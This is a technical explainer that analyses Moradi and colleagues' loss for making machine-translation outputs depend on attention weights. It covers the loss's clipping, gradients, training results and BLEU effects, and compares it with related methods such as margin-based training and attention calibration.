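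Because $\lambda$ is 1 and the three test weights add up to 1, the total for a correctly predicted token is the weighted average of $\log(p_k / p)$, where $p$ is the original probability and $p_k$ the probability under test $k$. In the example, $e^{-0.81}$ is about 0.45, so the altered weights leave "century" with an average of 45% of its original probability. Halving $p$ and every $p_k$ would not change the loss. The loss therefore trades translation quality against faithfulness one for one until the limit takes effect, so values of $\lambda$ below 1 are worth trying if BLEU falls.

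Moradi and colleagues describe their objective as based on "probability divergence", but their faithfulness term is the logarithm of one token's probability and, unlike the Jensen-Shannon divergence, doesn't include the original probability. A token whose probability is 0.3 both before and after the test contributes −1.20, while one whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5 contributes only −0.69. The cross-entropy supplies the comparison with the original probability, but only when the model's prediction matches the human translation.

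The loss can also rank two tokens differently from $F(M)$, which counts a token only if it changes under all three tests. A token whose probability is 0.3 under every test has a faithfulness term of −1.20 and probably passes, since some other token may well have more than 0.3. A token with probability 0.9 under ZeroOutMax and less than 0.08 under the other two tests has a lower term, −1.30, although it certainly fails ZeroOutMax. This happens because the loss sums over the tests, so success on one can make up for failure on another. Penalizing the largest of the three probabilities would follow the score more closely, but Moradi and colleagues don't report trying this.

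### Why the term needs a limit

Without a limit on the faithfulness term, a model can keep lowering its loss by making an already improbable token even less probable. Reducing a probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers its logarithm by 6.9. Someone reading a heatmap would not notice the difference, but in the total loss it could offset the increase from another token whose correct probability fell from 0.9 to 0.0009. Moradi and colleagues found that the term could grow arbitrarily large and interfere with learning, and that once the original token had a small probability, there was no need to reduce it further.

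They therefore clipped the losses at 2.5. Since $e^{-2.5}$ is about 0.082, lowering the original token's probability below 8.2% no longer reduces the loss. This is their practical answer to how large the response should be, a question that Ross and colleagues avoided. At 8.2%, the original token is very unlikely to remain the most probable one, but the threshold leaves a wide margin beyond the point at which the prediction changes. A token with a probability above 50% must still be the most probable one, and a token at 30% often no longer is, yet the loss keeps pushing its probability down to 8.2%.

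They write that they clip "losses more than 2.5 to 2.5 for each output token", but the faithfulness term as they define it is never positive, so an upper limit of 2.5 would have no effect. They presumably mean to limit the size of the logarithm, which in code requires a lower limit of −2.5.

It is also unclear whether the clip applies to each of the three logarithms or to their weighted sum. In the example, the unclipped weighted sum is −0.97, well inside the limit, so clipping the sum would have no effect and the total would be −0.87 instead of −0.81. The difference is small for this token, but with a clip on the sum, training could keep lowering the loss until the probability under RandomPermute reached about one in four million, if the other two probabilities stayed the same. Clipping each logarithm separately prevents this, so it is safer. Neither the thesis nor the workshop version mentions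 a clip, so a developer working from those alone would leave it out.

Research on unlearning, which tries to make a language model forget particular texts, shows that an unbounded loss term can damage a model. A common unlearning method minimises the same quantity, the log-probability of a token, on the texts to be forgotten. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) points out that this loss has no lower bound and can leave a model writing gibberish, even when a second term rewards normal text. In an experiment in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the method on its own drove the loss on the texts to be kept into the hundreds within about ten steps.

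The comparison with unlearning is limited because unlearning lowers a token's probability in its normal context, while the faithfulness term lowers it only when the attention weights are false. The cross-entropy loss also keeps training the model to predict that token under the true weights, which makes a collapse less likely. But the four calculations share nearly all their parameters, so an unbounded penalty on three of them can still damage the fourth.

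Some unlearning methods use a similar limit. *BLADE* (2026) clamps its loss so that the gradient is zero past a threshold. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) replaces the log-probability with a loss whose gradient fades as the token becomes less likely than it was in the original model. A loss that fades this way could also work for translation, using the token's probability under the true attention weights as the reference. This would avoid the cutoff at 8.2%, where the push on a token drops from nearly its maximum to zero.

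### Where the loss pushes hardest

How strongly the loss acts on a token depends on the gradient with respect to the token's logit, the number that the output layer gives it before the softmax. Moradi and colleagues don't calculate this gradient, and the following derivation is not theirs, but it needs only the definition of the softmax. Let $z_j$ be the logit of token $j$ under one set of altered weights, $p_j$ its probability and $p$ the probability of the original token $\hat{y}$. Then

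$$\log p = z_{\hat{y}} - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_{\hat{y}}} = 1 - p, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_j} = -p_j \;\; (j \neq \hat{y})$$

Each training step lowers the original token's logit in proportion to $1 - p$ and raises each other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. The test weight $w_k$ and $\lambda$ scale both changes.

The gradient is therefore smallest for the tokens that depend least on the attention weights. If "century" keeps a probability of 0.99 after ZeroOutMax, the prediction barely depends on the attention weights, but the gradient is only 0.01. At a probability of 0.1, the predicted token has almost certainly changed already, yet the gradient is 0.9. *CE-U* (2025) makes the same criticism of this loss in unlearning, where the gradient is also tiny for the tokens that the model predicts most confidently.

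An alternative is to minimise $-\log(1 - p)$. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced this penalty to stop language models repeating themselves. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_{\hat{y}}} \big( -\log(1-p) \big) = \frac{1}{1-p} \cdot p(1-p) = p$$

so the push is strongest on tokens that survive the stress test with high confidence and fades once they have changed. It needs no clip at the low end, because the penalty approaches zero as $p$ does.

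Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, propose a third form, $1/(2-p)$, whose gradient is $p(1-p)/(2-p)^2$. The table compares the three.

| Probability of the original token under altered weights | $\log p$, clipped at −2.5 | $-\log(1-p)$ | $1/(2-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
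| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Pei and colleagues, who train language models to avoid careless reasoning, give a reason for caution about $-\log(1-p)$, which otherwise looks like the natural penalty for faithfulness. They argue that tokens with a probability above 0.9 are mostly punctuation, prepositions and fixed phrases. A penalty with gradient $p$ penalizes these tokens most and can damage the model's basic command of the language. Their own penalty is weak when the probability is near 0 or 1 and strongest at about two thirds.

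The same objection applies to translation. Tokens that keep a probability of 0.99 in a stress test will often be ones like the "'t" after "don", which follow from the English alone. Penalizing them strongly would train the decoder to write something other than "'t" after "don" whenever its attention weights are wrong. The $\log p$ penalty has little effect on such tokens, though this seems to be unintended. It would also have little effect on a "century" that the decoder had guessed with equal confidence, which is the case the loss is meant to correct.

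A developer who switches to $-\log(1-p)$ should also retune $\lambda$. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses this penalty on confident wrong answers with a weight of only 0.0001. Raising the weight to 0.0003 lowered the model's score on a mathematics competition from 35.4% to 26.7%, and a weight of 0.0005 gave 30.2%. The paper attributes this sensitivity to a factor of $p/(1-p)$ in the gradients of all the other tokens, which is 99 when $p$ is 0.99. That overstates the danger, because the factor multiplies probabilities that sum to only 0.01, so those gradients add up to 0.99, the same size as the gradient of the penalised token. The measured sensitivity is still a reason for caution, although the task was very different from translation.

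The gradients also show how the loss can make an output depend on attention. In the worked example, the faithfulness term pushes the logit of "century" down with a strength of 0.20 under ZeroOutMax ($0.5 \times 0.4$) and 0.225 under Uniform ($0.375 \times 0.6$). Under RandomPermute the push is zero because of the clip. The cross-entropy pushes the same logit up by 0.10 under the true weights. All four calculations use the same decoder state $s_t$, so lowering the logit by changing what $s_t$ contributes would also make "century" less likely under the true weights and raise the cross-entropy. Both terms can fall together only if the logit comes to depend on the context vector, the one input that differs between the four calculations. A later section discusses whether this makes the weights a better explanation.

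The analysis covers a single step on a single token, so it can't predict the result of a whole training run. In the experiments, function words gained far more faithfulness than content words, even though many function words start with the high confidence that gives the weakest push.

### Which tokens to penalise

The faithfulness term penalises $\hat{y}_t$, the model's own prediction, whether or not it agrees with the human translation. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's condition that researchers should not judge explanations against gold labels. If the term used the human translation instead, it would sometimes penalise a word the model had not chosen, and that word's probability under altered weights would not help explain why the model chose a different one.

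When the model's prediction is wrong, the two parts of the loss are computed from the probabilities of different tokens. Suppose the model gives "decade" a probability of 0.5 and the correct "century" 0.3, and that "decade" gets 0.4 under ZeroOutMax, 0.3 under Uniform and 0.05 under RandomPermute. The cross-entropy is 1.20 and the faithfulness term is −1.22, so the total is close to zero. The cross-entropy raises the probability of "century" and lowers that of "decade" under the true weights, while the faithfulness term lowers the probability of "decade" under the altered ones. The terms conflict when the predicted token is correct, but not here, because neither raises the probability of "decade".

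During training, the decoder normally receives the earlier words of the human translation, so the prediction $\hat{y}_t$ is the model's most probable next token after a correct beginning. At test time, when the developer measures $F(M)$, the model continues from its own words, including its mistakes. Training never applies the faithfulness term in that setting, so a developer should measure $F(M)$ on translations the model generates rather than infer it from the training loss.

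The remaining choice is whether to penalise function words. They make up most of the output, so they supply most of the faithfulness terms unless they are exempted. Moradi and colleagues mention in a footnote that developers can leave function words out of the objective if they don't want them to depend on attention. They report no run that does so, and they suggest that the dependence could also improve the translation, because attention can help the decoder with words that depend on a distant part of the sentence.

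One reason to exempt some tokens from the loss is that certain function words, like the "of" in "is fond of", have no counterpart in the source sentence, so forcing them to depend on the attention weights creates a link that explains nothing. However, the heatmap for an exempt token stays as unreliable as before, which matters most for the end-of-sentence token.

A fixed list of function words is also a crude way to choose which tokens to exempt. "This" is on such a list but usually depends on the source sentence, and "course" is not on it but mostly follows "of". Pei and colleagues faced a similar problem and used the model's own probabilities to sort the tokens. They penalise a token only if a prompt that encourages careless reasoning makes it more likely than an ordinary prompt does. A translation model could have a comparable filter based on how well the English words alone predict each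 token. The developer could train a language model only on English and reduce the penalty for tokens that this model predicts with near certainty. This would exempt the "'t" after "don" and keep the penalty on "this". But it would also exempt content words that the decoder guesses from the English, such as "century" after "for the last", if the guess is confident enough. For a developer who wants to catch such guesses, the published loss with no exemption is the safer starting point.

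## Training a translation model with the loss, and the effect on faithfulness and translation quality

Moradi and colleagues trained their models in two stages, with cross-entropy alone until they translated normally and then with the full loss. They had first tried including the faithfulness term from the start, but those models trained poorly. They found that a model struggles to learn the faithfulness constraint before it can give correct translations a reasonable probability.

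The formula suggests a reason for the failure, although Moradi and colleagues don't work it out. For a correctly predicted token, the total loss depends only on how far its probability falls from $p$ under the true weights to $p_k$ under the stress tests. In a new network the attention weights are usually close to equal, so the stress tests hardly change the context vector and $p_k$ is almost the same as $p$. The cross-entropy then pushes the correct token's probability up and the faithfulness term pushes it down equally hard. The total stays at about zero, so raising $p$ doesn't reduce the loss. The limit on the faithfulness term stops this downward push only while the token's probability is below 8.2%. After ordinary training the weights favour a few source words, so altering the weights produces a different context vector, and the model can lower $p_k$ without lowering $p$.

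A practical version of the procedure looks like this:

1. Train the model with cross-entropy until its BLEU score on the validation data stops improving.
2. Make two copies. Continue training one with the full loss and the other with cross-entropy alone, for the same number of steps.
3. Save both copies at regular intervals. For each saved version, or checkpoint, translate the validation data and measure BLEU and $F(M)$, with separate scores for content words and function words.
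4. Discard every checkpoint whose BLEU is more than 0.5 below the best one. Of the rest, choose the one with the highest $F(M)$.
5. Translate the test data with the chosen checkpoint, and report BLEU and $F(M)$ for that same model.

Moradi and colleagues used the rule in step 4 because they wanted a model that was both accurate and faithful. They also gave the comparison model extra training, as in step 2. They don't report how many steps the fine-tuning took. They didn't do step 5, which makes their results on translation quality harder to interpret.

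### The data and the model

The experiments cover Czech-to-English and German-to-English translation, with data from IWSLT 2016 and IWSLT 2014 respectively. Moradi's thesis gives the dataset sizes.

| | Czech-English | German-English |
|---|---|---|
| Training sentence pairs | 101,225 | 160,239 |
| Validation sentence pairs | 4,601 | 7,283 |
| Test sentence pairs | 5,716 | 6,750 |
| Tokens in the test translation | 115,993 | 139,465 |

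The model has the same two-layer LSTM design and 50,000-word vocabularies as in the 2019 study, with hidden states and word vectors of 500 numbers. Of its roughly 82 million parameters, 75 million are in the two word-vector tables and the output layer (50,000 × 500 each), which have little to do with attention. Moradi and colleagues removed training sentences longer than 50 tokens and used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001. Training each model took twelve hours on two consumer graphics cards (GTX 1080 Ti).

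### How far the score rose

The table gives $F(M)$ with all three stress tests combined. Each row is a model that Moradi and colleagues trained with a different loss. The last column combines function words and content words for German-English, weighted by their shares of the output (68% and 32%).

| Training loss | Czech: content | Czech: function | German: content | German: function | German: all words |
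|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 78% | 33% | 76% | 32% | 46% |
| + ZeroOutMax term | 86% | 74% | 87% | 82% | 84% |
| + Uniform term | 83% | 54% | 80% | 58% | 65% |
| + RandomPermute term | 83% | 71% | 82% | 72% | 75% |
| + all three terms | 89% | 82% | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| + entropy penalty | 73% | 33% | 76% | 33% | 47% |

With all three terms, the German-English score rises from $0.32 \times 76 + 0.68 \times 32 \approx 46\%$ to $0.32 \times 89 + 0.68 \times 86 \approx 87\%$. The Czech-English score rises from about 47% to about 84%. In the German-English test set, the number of tokens that survive at least one stress test drops from roughly 75,000 to 18,000. The overall scores are approximate because the 68/32 split comes from the ordinary model's output, and the retrained model's split may differ slightly.

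Function words account for about nine tenths of the overall gain, because they improved by 54 percentage points, compared with 13 for content words, and there are twice as many of them. A reader who uses heatmaps mainly to see where a noun or a verb came from will therefore notice a smaller improvement than the total suggests. Still, the share of German-English content words that survive at least one test falls by more than half, from 24% to 11%.

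Moradi and colleagues think that the faithfulness term strengthens the connection between the decoder and the attention weights. It could do this more for function words, which depended on the weights least to begin with. Function words also seem to have made most of their gain by the first checkpoint shown in the paper's plot of scores over successive checkpoints, since the plot covers only the range from about 76% to 88% for German-English.

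Nearly all the remaining failures happen under ZeroOutMax. After training with all three terms, 98% of German-English content words change under both Uniform and RandomPermute, but only 91% change under ZeroOutMax. For function words, 100% change under Uniform, 99% under RandomPermute and 87% under ZeroOutMax. ZeroOutMax moves the largest weight to positions that already had some, and these are often neighbours whose encoder states contain much of the same information. Some of these failures may be harmless. If two adjacent German words together justify one English word, a model that can still write the English word after losing one of them is not necessarily unfaithful.

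### Parts of speech

Moradi and colleagues also scored the output by part of speech. Every category improved in both language pairs, and the categories with the least lexical meaning gained most, as expected from the results for function words. For German-English, particles (words such as "to" before a verb) rose from 0.13 to 0.63, punctuation from 0.19 to 0.70, prepositions from 0.30 to 0.75 and determiners such as "the" from 0.35 to 0.74. Verbs rose from 0.47 to 0.80 and nouns from 0.63 to 0.87. Numerals rose only from 0.84 to 0.86, probably because they were already high. In Czech-English, particles remained the weakest category after training, at 0.50.

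These figures can't be combined with the main results, which imply an overall score of about 87% after training. No German-English category scores above 0.87, and several are at or below 0.75, so their average must be well below 87%. The breakdown has no row for conjunctions and may leave out the end-of-sentence token, but "and" and that token together make up less than 8% of the output, too little to close the gap. The ordinary model shows a similar mismatch. Its nouns score 0.63, its adjectives 0.68 and its verbs 0.47, but its content words score 76% in the main results. Auxiliary verbs such as "is", which the main results count as function words, would lower the verb score in the breakdown, but they don't explain the noun score.

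The breakdown must therefore come from different checkpoints or a different way of counting, and neither the thesis nor the 2021 paper mentions this. The breakdown is a reasonable guide to which categories gain most, but it is not a suitable benchmark for a new model.

### Training on one stress test and passing the others

Moradi and colleagues trained some models with only one stress test in the loss and then measured them on all three. Scores on the other two tests mostly improved, which suggests that the models had not merely learned to react to one particular alteration. The table shows results for German-English function words, where the differences are largest.

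| Stress test used in training | ZeroOutMax | Uniform | RandomPermute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 48% | 64% |
| ZeroOutMax | 87% | 95% | 97% |
| Uniform | 60% | 100% | 95% |
| RandomPermute | 74% | 97% | 98% |
| All three | 87% | 100% | 99% |

Training on ZeroOutMax alone transfers best to the other two stress tests, where the model does almost as well as models trained on those tests. Over all words, the ZeroOutMax term alone gives a score of 84% for German-English, compared with 87% for all three terms, and about 78% for Czech-English, compared with 84%. Each stress test requires another pass through an output layer with 50,000 entries, so a developer with little computing power could reasonably start with ZeroOutMax alone.

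Uniform transfers worst. It left the ZeroOutMax score of German-English content words at 81% and lowered their RandomPermute score from 93% to 91%. This may be because an even average of all the encoder states looks unlike the context vectors that ordinary attention produces. The decoder can then learn to recognise such vectors and change its output, without depending more on which source word has the largest weight. A rescaled ZeroOutMax vector looks much more like a normal one, so this shortcut is harder to learn. Moradi and colleagues did not test whether the decoder learns it.

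The transfer results are encouraging but don't establish that the training generalises, because in all three tests the weights change a lot and the output is supposed to change too. A tougher test would include alterations not used in training, as well as some that should usually leave a faithful model's output word unchanged, such as the OnlyMax change from the 2019 study.

### Sharper attention did not raise faithfulness

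A heatmap is easier to read when each output word has one dark square. It would be convenient if such attention were also more faithful, and there is an argument that it should be. If nearly all the weight is on one source word, that word's encoder state makes up nearly all of the context vector, and removing it should have a large effect. Moradi and colleagues tested this by training a model with a penalty on the entropy of the attention weights. Entropy is low when the weight is concentrated and high when it is spread out:

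$$\text{Ent}(\alpha_t) = -\sum_i \alpha_{ti} \log \alpha_{ti}, \qquad \text{NormEnt}(\alpha_t) = \frac{\text{Ent}(\alpha_t)}{\log m}$$

Dividing the entropy by $\log m$, its maximum for a sentence of $m$ tokens, gives a number between 0 and 1 and makes sentences of different lengths comparable. The penalty had a weight of 0.04 in the loss.

| Model | Czech-English: entropy | Czech-English: normalised | German-English: entropy | German-English: normalised |
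|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Faithfulness term | 0.84 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.14 |

An entropy of 0.69 corresponds to equal weights on two source words, and 0.35 is equivalent to about 1.4 words, so the penalty made the attention much sharper. But the faithfulness scores did not rise, except for German-English function words, which went from 32% to 33%. German-English content words stayed at 76%. In Czech-English, content words fell from 78% to 73% and function words stayed at 33%.

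Moradi and colleagues conclude that sharper attention weights change the context vector but do not make the decoder depend on it more. This fits the formulas, because the entropy penalty acts on the attention weights, and the decoder can still ignore the context vector however concentrated those weights are. The experiment tested only one penalty weight, so it can't rule out that another would help.

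The faithfulness term also made the attention slightly more diffuse, a small drawback for anyone who wants clean heatmaps. This is probably because a model with several useful source words loses less when it spreads its weights, but nobody has examined this. A developer who needs attention to be both faithful and sharp would have to combine the two terms, and Moradi and colleagues do not report doing so.

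### Translation quality

To compare translation quality, Moradi and colleagues trained three independent models with the ordinary loss and three with the faithfulness loss for each language pair. They gave the ordinary models additional training steps so that any difference would come from the faithfulness term and not from longer training. The thesis and the 2021 paper mention these additional steps, but the workshop paper does not.

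| Average BLEU of three models | Ordinary loss | Faithfulness loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech-English | 19.68 | 20.40 | +0.72 |
| German-English | 24.85 | 25.21 | +0.36 |

Moradi and colleagues report a p-value below 0.01 from paired bootstrap resampling, which draws many new test sets from the original one, with some sentences repeated and others left out, and checks how often the better system remains ahead. The result therefore doesn't depend on a few sentences in the test set. But the test doesn't measure how much BLEU varies between training runs, and they don't give the scores of the individual runs. With three runs on each side, a difference of 0.36 could be partly due to chance.

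The gain is also modest compared with those from other regularisation methods, which stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. On German-English data from the same competition, *Layer-wise Regularized Dropout for Neural Language Models* (2024) raised the BLEU of a newer type of network from 34.64 to 37.87 with a variant of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. A developer who only wants better translations has more effective options. The important result is that a much higher faithfulness score did not come with worse translations, at least in these experiments.

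### Why BLEU might have risen

Moradi and colleagues offer two explanations for the improvement. The first is that the faithfulness term is a form of regularisation, which may stop the decoder from relying too much on its implicit language model, that is, on predicting the next word from the English written so far. The second is that a model learns to translate better when its attention weights have to account for every word it produces, as in the work of Ross and colleagues on training models to be right for the right reasons.

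Their examples fit the explanation about the language model. For the German "es ist alles hier" ("it's all here"), the ordinary model wrote "it's all right", a very common English phrase. For "im norden" ("in the north"), it wrote "from north america". The retrained model wrote "it's all here" and "from north". In both cases, altering the attention weights had not changed the ordinary model's output. In a third example, the ordinary model translated "sie drängten wasser aus dem land heraus" as "they kept running water from the land", and the retrained one wrote "they pushed water out of the country". The retrained model got the verb right but mistranslated "land", which here means land, not a country. Moradi and colleagues chose the examples to show cases where their model did better, so the examples illustrate the explanation but don't test it.

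A more direct test of the idea comes from Miao, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Prevent the Language Model from being Overconfident in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a separate language model that sees only the English (or other target language) written so far, and compared its predictions with those of the translation model. For each token of the human translation they define the margin as

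$$\Delta(t) = p_{NMT}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - p_{LM}(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where $p_{NMT}$ is the translation model's probability and $p_{LM}$ the language model's. A large margin means that the source sentence $x$ contributed a lot to the prediction. A margin near zero means that the translation model does no better than a model that has never seen the source sentence. Their loss adds a penalty on small margins to the cross-entropy:

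$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ce} + \lambda_M \sum_t \big(1 - p_{NMT}(t)\big) \, \frac{1 - \Delta(t)^5}{2}$$

The factor $1 - p_{NMT}(t)$ reduces the penalty for tokens that the model already predicts well. As in Moradi and colleagues' work, the model first trains for 150,000 steps in the ordinary way (alongside the language model), then for another 150,000 with the new loss. The ordinary models used for comparison also train for 300,000 steps.

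They tested the method on three much larger translation tasks. In an extended version, the loss also skips training pairs in which more than 30 or 40% of the tokens have a negative margin, because these pairs are usually mismatched. For example, one Chinese sentence about twins with different characters was paired with an English sentence about a mother keeping the peace between two men.

| Task | Training pairs | Ordinary model | + shared language model | + margin loss | + skipping mismatched pairs |
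|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-German | 4.5 million | 27.22 | 27.97 | 28.47 | 28.58 |
| English-French | 36 million | 41.07 | 41.14 | 41.56 | 41.70 |
| Chinese-English | 20.5 million | 25.75 | 25.90 | 26.94 | 27.25 |

The second column of scores is for a model that trains jointly with the language model and shares some parameters with it, but has no margin loss. Adding the margin loss raises BLEU by a further 0.4 to 1.0. As intended, it also raised the average margin, from 0.33 to 0.44 on a sample of Chinese-English training data. Three annotators rated 100 Chinese-English translations on a scale of 1 to 5. The rating for adequacy, meaning how fully a translation conveys the source, rose from 4.04 for the ordinary model to 4.41 for the extended version, and fluency rose from 4.66 to 4.91.

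Miao and colleagues provide good evidence that translation models rely too much on their own output and that discouraging this improves translations. This makes the language-model explanation plausible for the LSTM models as well. But Moradi and colleagues never measured the margin or anything similar, so we don't know whether their models came to rely less on the English context. A rise in $F(M)$ doesn't prove that they did, because a decoder could still predict from the English under its true attention weights and change its word only when the context vector was abnormal. An easy way to settle this would be to train a small language model on the English side of the data and compare average margins before and after fine-tuning.

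The same results count against the idea that translations improve because the model's attention justifies its output. The margin loss rewards the model for using the source sentence by any route, regardless of the attention weights, and it still raised BLEU. Evidence from other tasks is not encouraging either. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) trained four language models with a loss term that steers attention towards the tokens that justify an answer. Averaged over three runs, performance improved in 6 of 14 tasks for each of two models, 7 for another and 8 for the fourth. That is 27 of 56 combinations, about what one would expect if the method had no general effect. This loss steers attention towards particular tokens, whereas that of Moradi and colleagues only requires the output to depend on the attention weights. Still, the result suggests that better-placed attention does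 not reliably produce better answers.

Noise in the attention weights may improve translation by itself. *DropAttention* (2019) randomly removed attention weights while training an English-German model, and adding this to standard dropout raised BLEU from 27.3 to 28.32. The method has no faithfulness term. If anything, it weakens the link between attention and output, because the model learns to produce the correct word even when some weights are missing. Moradi and colleagues' loss strengthens that link and also improved BLEU, so a BLEU gain alone can't show that a stronger link is useful. They don't say how much dropout their LSTM used, and almost any extra noise would help an under-regularised baseline.

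They don't discuss another possible explanation for the gain in BLEU. When the model predicts a wrong word, making that word less likely under the altered weights probably also makes it a little less likely under the true weights. The loss would then work partly as an extra penalty on mistakes, and attention would have little to do with the improvement. A developer could check this by applying the faithfulness term only to tokens that the model predicts correctly. If BLEU no longer improves, the gain came from penalising errors.

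### What the trade-off evidence lacks

Moradi and colleagues say that their objective improves faithfulness "without reducing the translation quality". Their experiments support this in the settings they tested, but are poor evidence of how faithfulness and quality trade off in general.

They report results only for $\lambda = 1$. A developer would want to know how BLEU and $F(M)$ change as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to, say, 2. Perhaps 0.3 would bring most of the gain in faithfulness with better translations, or 2 would start to damage them. Miao and colleagues ran such a search for $\lambda_M$ on each task's validation data and found the best BLEU at 5 for English-German and at 8 for the other two tasks. They also compared different shapes for the penalty. On Chinese-English, a linear function of the margin gave 26.13 BLEU and the fifth-power function above gave 26.94. Removing the factor $1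 - p_{NMT}(t)$ lowered the score to 25.85, slightly below the model without any margin loss. Changes to the faithfulness loss could easily have effects of this size.

The faithfulness scores and the BLEU scores also seem to come from different models. Moradi and colleagues chose the checkpoints for the faithfulness results by the rule in step 4, which accepts a drop of up to 0.5 BLEU on the validation data in exchange for a higher $F(M)$. They then trained three new models of each kind for the BLEU comparison, and don't say how they selected those checkpoints or what their faithfulness scores were. The model with a faithfulness score of 87% might therefore translate slightly worse than the one with a BLEU of 25.21. The permitted drop is larger than the German-English gain of 0.36, and the published results don't show how well the most faithful model translates.

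The training sets are small. Even the German-English set has only 160,239 sentence pairs, while the smallest task of Miao and colleagues has 4.5 million. Regularisation generally helps most where data are scarce, and the results of both groups fit that pattern. The faithfulness loss improved BLEU twice as much for Czech-English, which has fewer sentence pairs, as for German-English. For Miao and colleagues, joint training with a language model raised BLEU by 0.75 on their smallest task and by only 0.07 and 0.15 on the others, which they suspect is due to the amount of data. On a large data set, the BLEU gain from the faithfulness loss could well disappear. More importantly, the experiments don't show whether BLEU would fall.

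Moradi and colleagues did not ask people to judge the translations. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings applies only to measuring faithfulness, and human judgement is the usual standard for translation quality. BLEU counts overlapping words, so it could miss a change in the kind of errors a model makes. The loss makes function words depend on attention, and a misplaced "of" or "the" lowers BLEU only slightly but reads badly. Miao and colleagues point out that a model sometimes should rely on its own output, for instance when the next word is a determiner, but they expect that a larger margin on such words can still help. Their fluency ratings did not suffer, which is mild reassurance for developers who worry about penalising function words.

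Both language pairs have English as the target language, and Moradi names other targets as future work. English has few inflections, but in a language such as Czech, the ending of a word often depends on both the source sentence and the words already written. This makes it less clear which parts of the output should depend on attention.

### Later use, and the age of the architecture

There appears to be no published replication of the training experiments. Later work more often cites the method than uses it. For example, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, list the 2021 paper among earlier studies that alter important source tokens and observe the effect on translation. They evaluate explanations by giving them to a second model and measuring how much better it translates, and they do not train with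 the faithfulness loss.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful explanation, one of which is that the model was trained on the kind of altered states the explanation relies on. For example, if an explanation depends on masking parts of the text, the model should have seen masked text in training. An ordinary LSTM translation model fails this condition because its training never includes the context vectors that the stress tests produce, while a model fine-tuned with the faithfulness loss meets it. This is an argument for such training, but it also complicates the comparison between 46% and 87%, since the two models differ in their exposure to these context vectors during training as well as in how much they depend on attention.

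The results come from an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that translation systems have largely replaced with Transformers. Transformers compute many sets of attention weights in parallel, called heads, over several layers. Moradi and colleagues left Transformers out because different heads may be faithful to different degrees, which makes it hard to define a single faithfulness score for the model. On German-English data from the same competition, the ordinary Transformer in *BayesFormer* (2022) reaches 34.5 BLEU with 34.5 million parameters, compared with 24.85 for the LSTM with 82 million. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the two studies may have prepared the text differently, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of nearly ten points.

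A better model may also be harder to train for faithfulness. Moradi and colleagues expect larger decoders to guess more words from the English alone. If they do, the loss's weak effect on confident guesses becomes a bigger problem. The words that most need the training would then respond to it most slowly, so it would help to measure $F(M)$ early in fine-tuning, before committing to a full run.

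## Other training methods that tie outputs to attention

A stress test alters one set of attention weights, but a Transformer has many. The standard translation model has six decoder layers, each with eight heads that attend to the source sentence, so it computes 48 sets of weights over the source sentence for every output token. The heads can favour different source words, so there is no single largest weight to remove. If a tester changes the weights in one head, the other 47 may still supply the same information.

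Moradi and colleagues left this problem to future work. Later researchers have mostly connected attention to outputs in other ways, either by moving the weights towards the words that matter or by changing the encoder states that the weights combine.

### Moving attention to the important source words

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Calibration for Transformer in Neural Machine Translation*, added a small network to a Transformer to search for the source positions that each output word depends on. The model then gives those positions more weight. Each head in each layer has its own search, so the researchers did not have to merge the 48 sets of attention weights into one.

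For each source position $i$ at output step $t$, the added network computes a mask value $\mu_{ti}$ between 0 and 1. It uses the same ingredients as attention, a query vector $q_t$ from the decoder and a key vector $k_i$ from the encoder, with its own learned matrices:

$$\mu_{ti} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{(q_t W^Q)(k_i W^K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The mask then mixes each attention weight with the average weight $1/m$:

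$$\alpha'_{ti} = \mu_{ti}\,\alpha_{ti} + (1-\mu_{ti})\,\frac{1}{m}$$

A mask value of 1 leaves the weight unchanged, and a value of 0 replaces it with the average. Setting every mask value to 0 would give the Uniform stress test.

The mask network learns to do as much damage as possible with as little change as possible. Its loss is

$$L_{mask} = -L_{NMT}(\alpha') + \beta\,\lVert 1-\mu_t \rVert_2$$

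where $L_{NMT}(\alpha')$ is the cross-entropy of the translation model under the altered weights. Minimising the first term makes the translation worse, and the second term, with weight $\beta$, charges the network for every weight it alters. A low mask value should therefore mark a position that the translation needs. The model raises the weight there by a factor of up to $e$, or about 2.7:

$$\alpha^c_{ti} = \alpha_{ti}\, e^{1-\mu_{ti}}$$

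If the mask is 0.1 for the first word and 0.9 for the others, the weights (0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05) from the earlier example give altered weights of about (0.30, 0.16, 0.12, 0.07), so the first word loses more than half its weight. The raised weights, rescaled to sum to one, are about (0.84, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03).

Under the mask formula, a low mask value increases the weight of any word whose weight is below the average, a problem Lu and colleagues don't discuss. If the increase harms the translation, the word is probably a distraction, but the model will still raise its attention to that word. The effect is small in long sentences because the average weight is small. Replacing the weight with zero instead of the average would avoid the problem.

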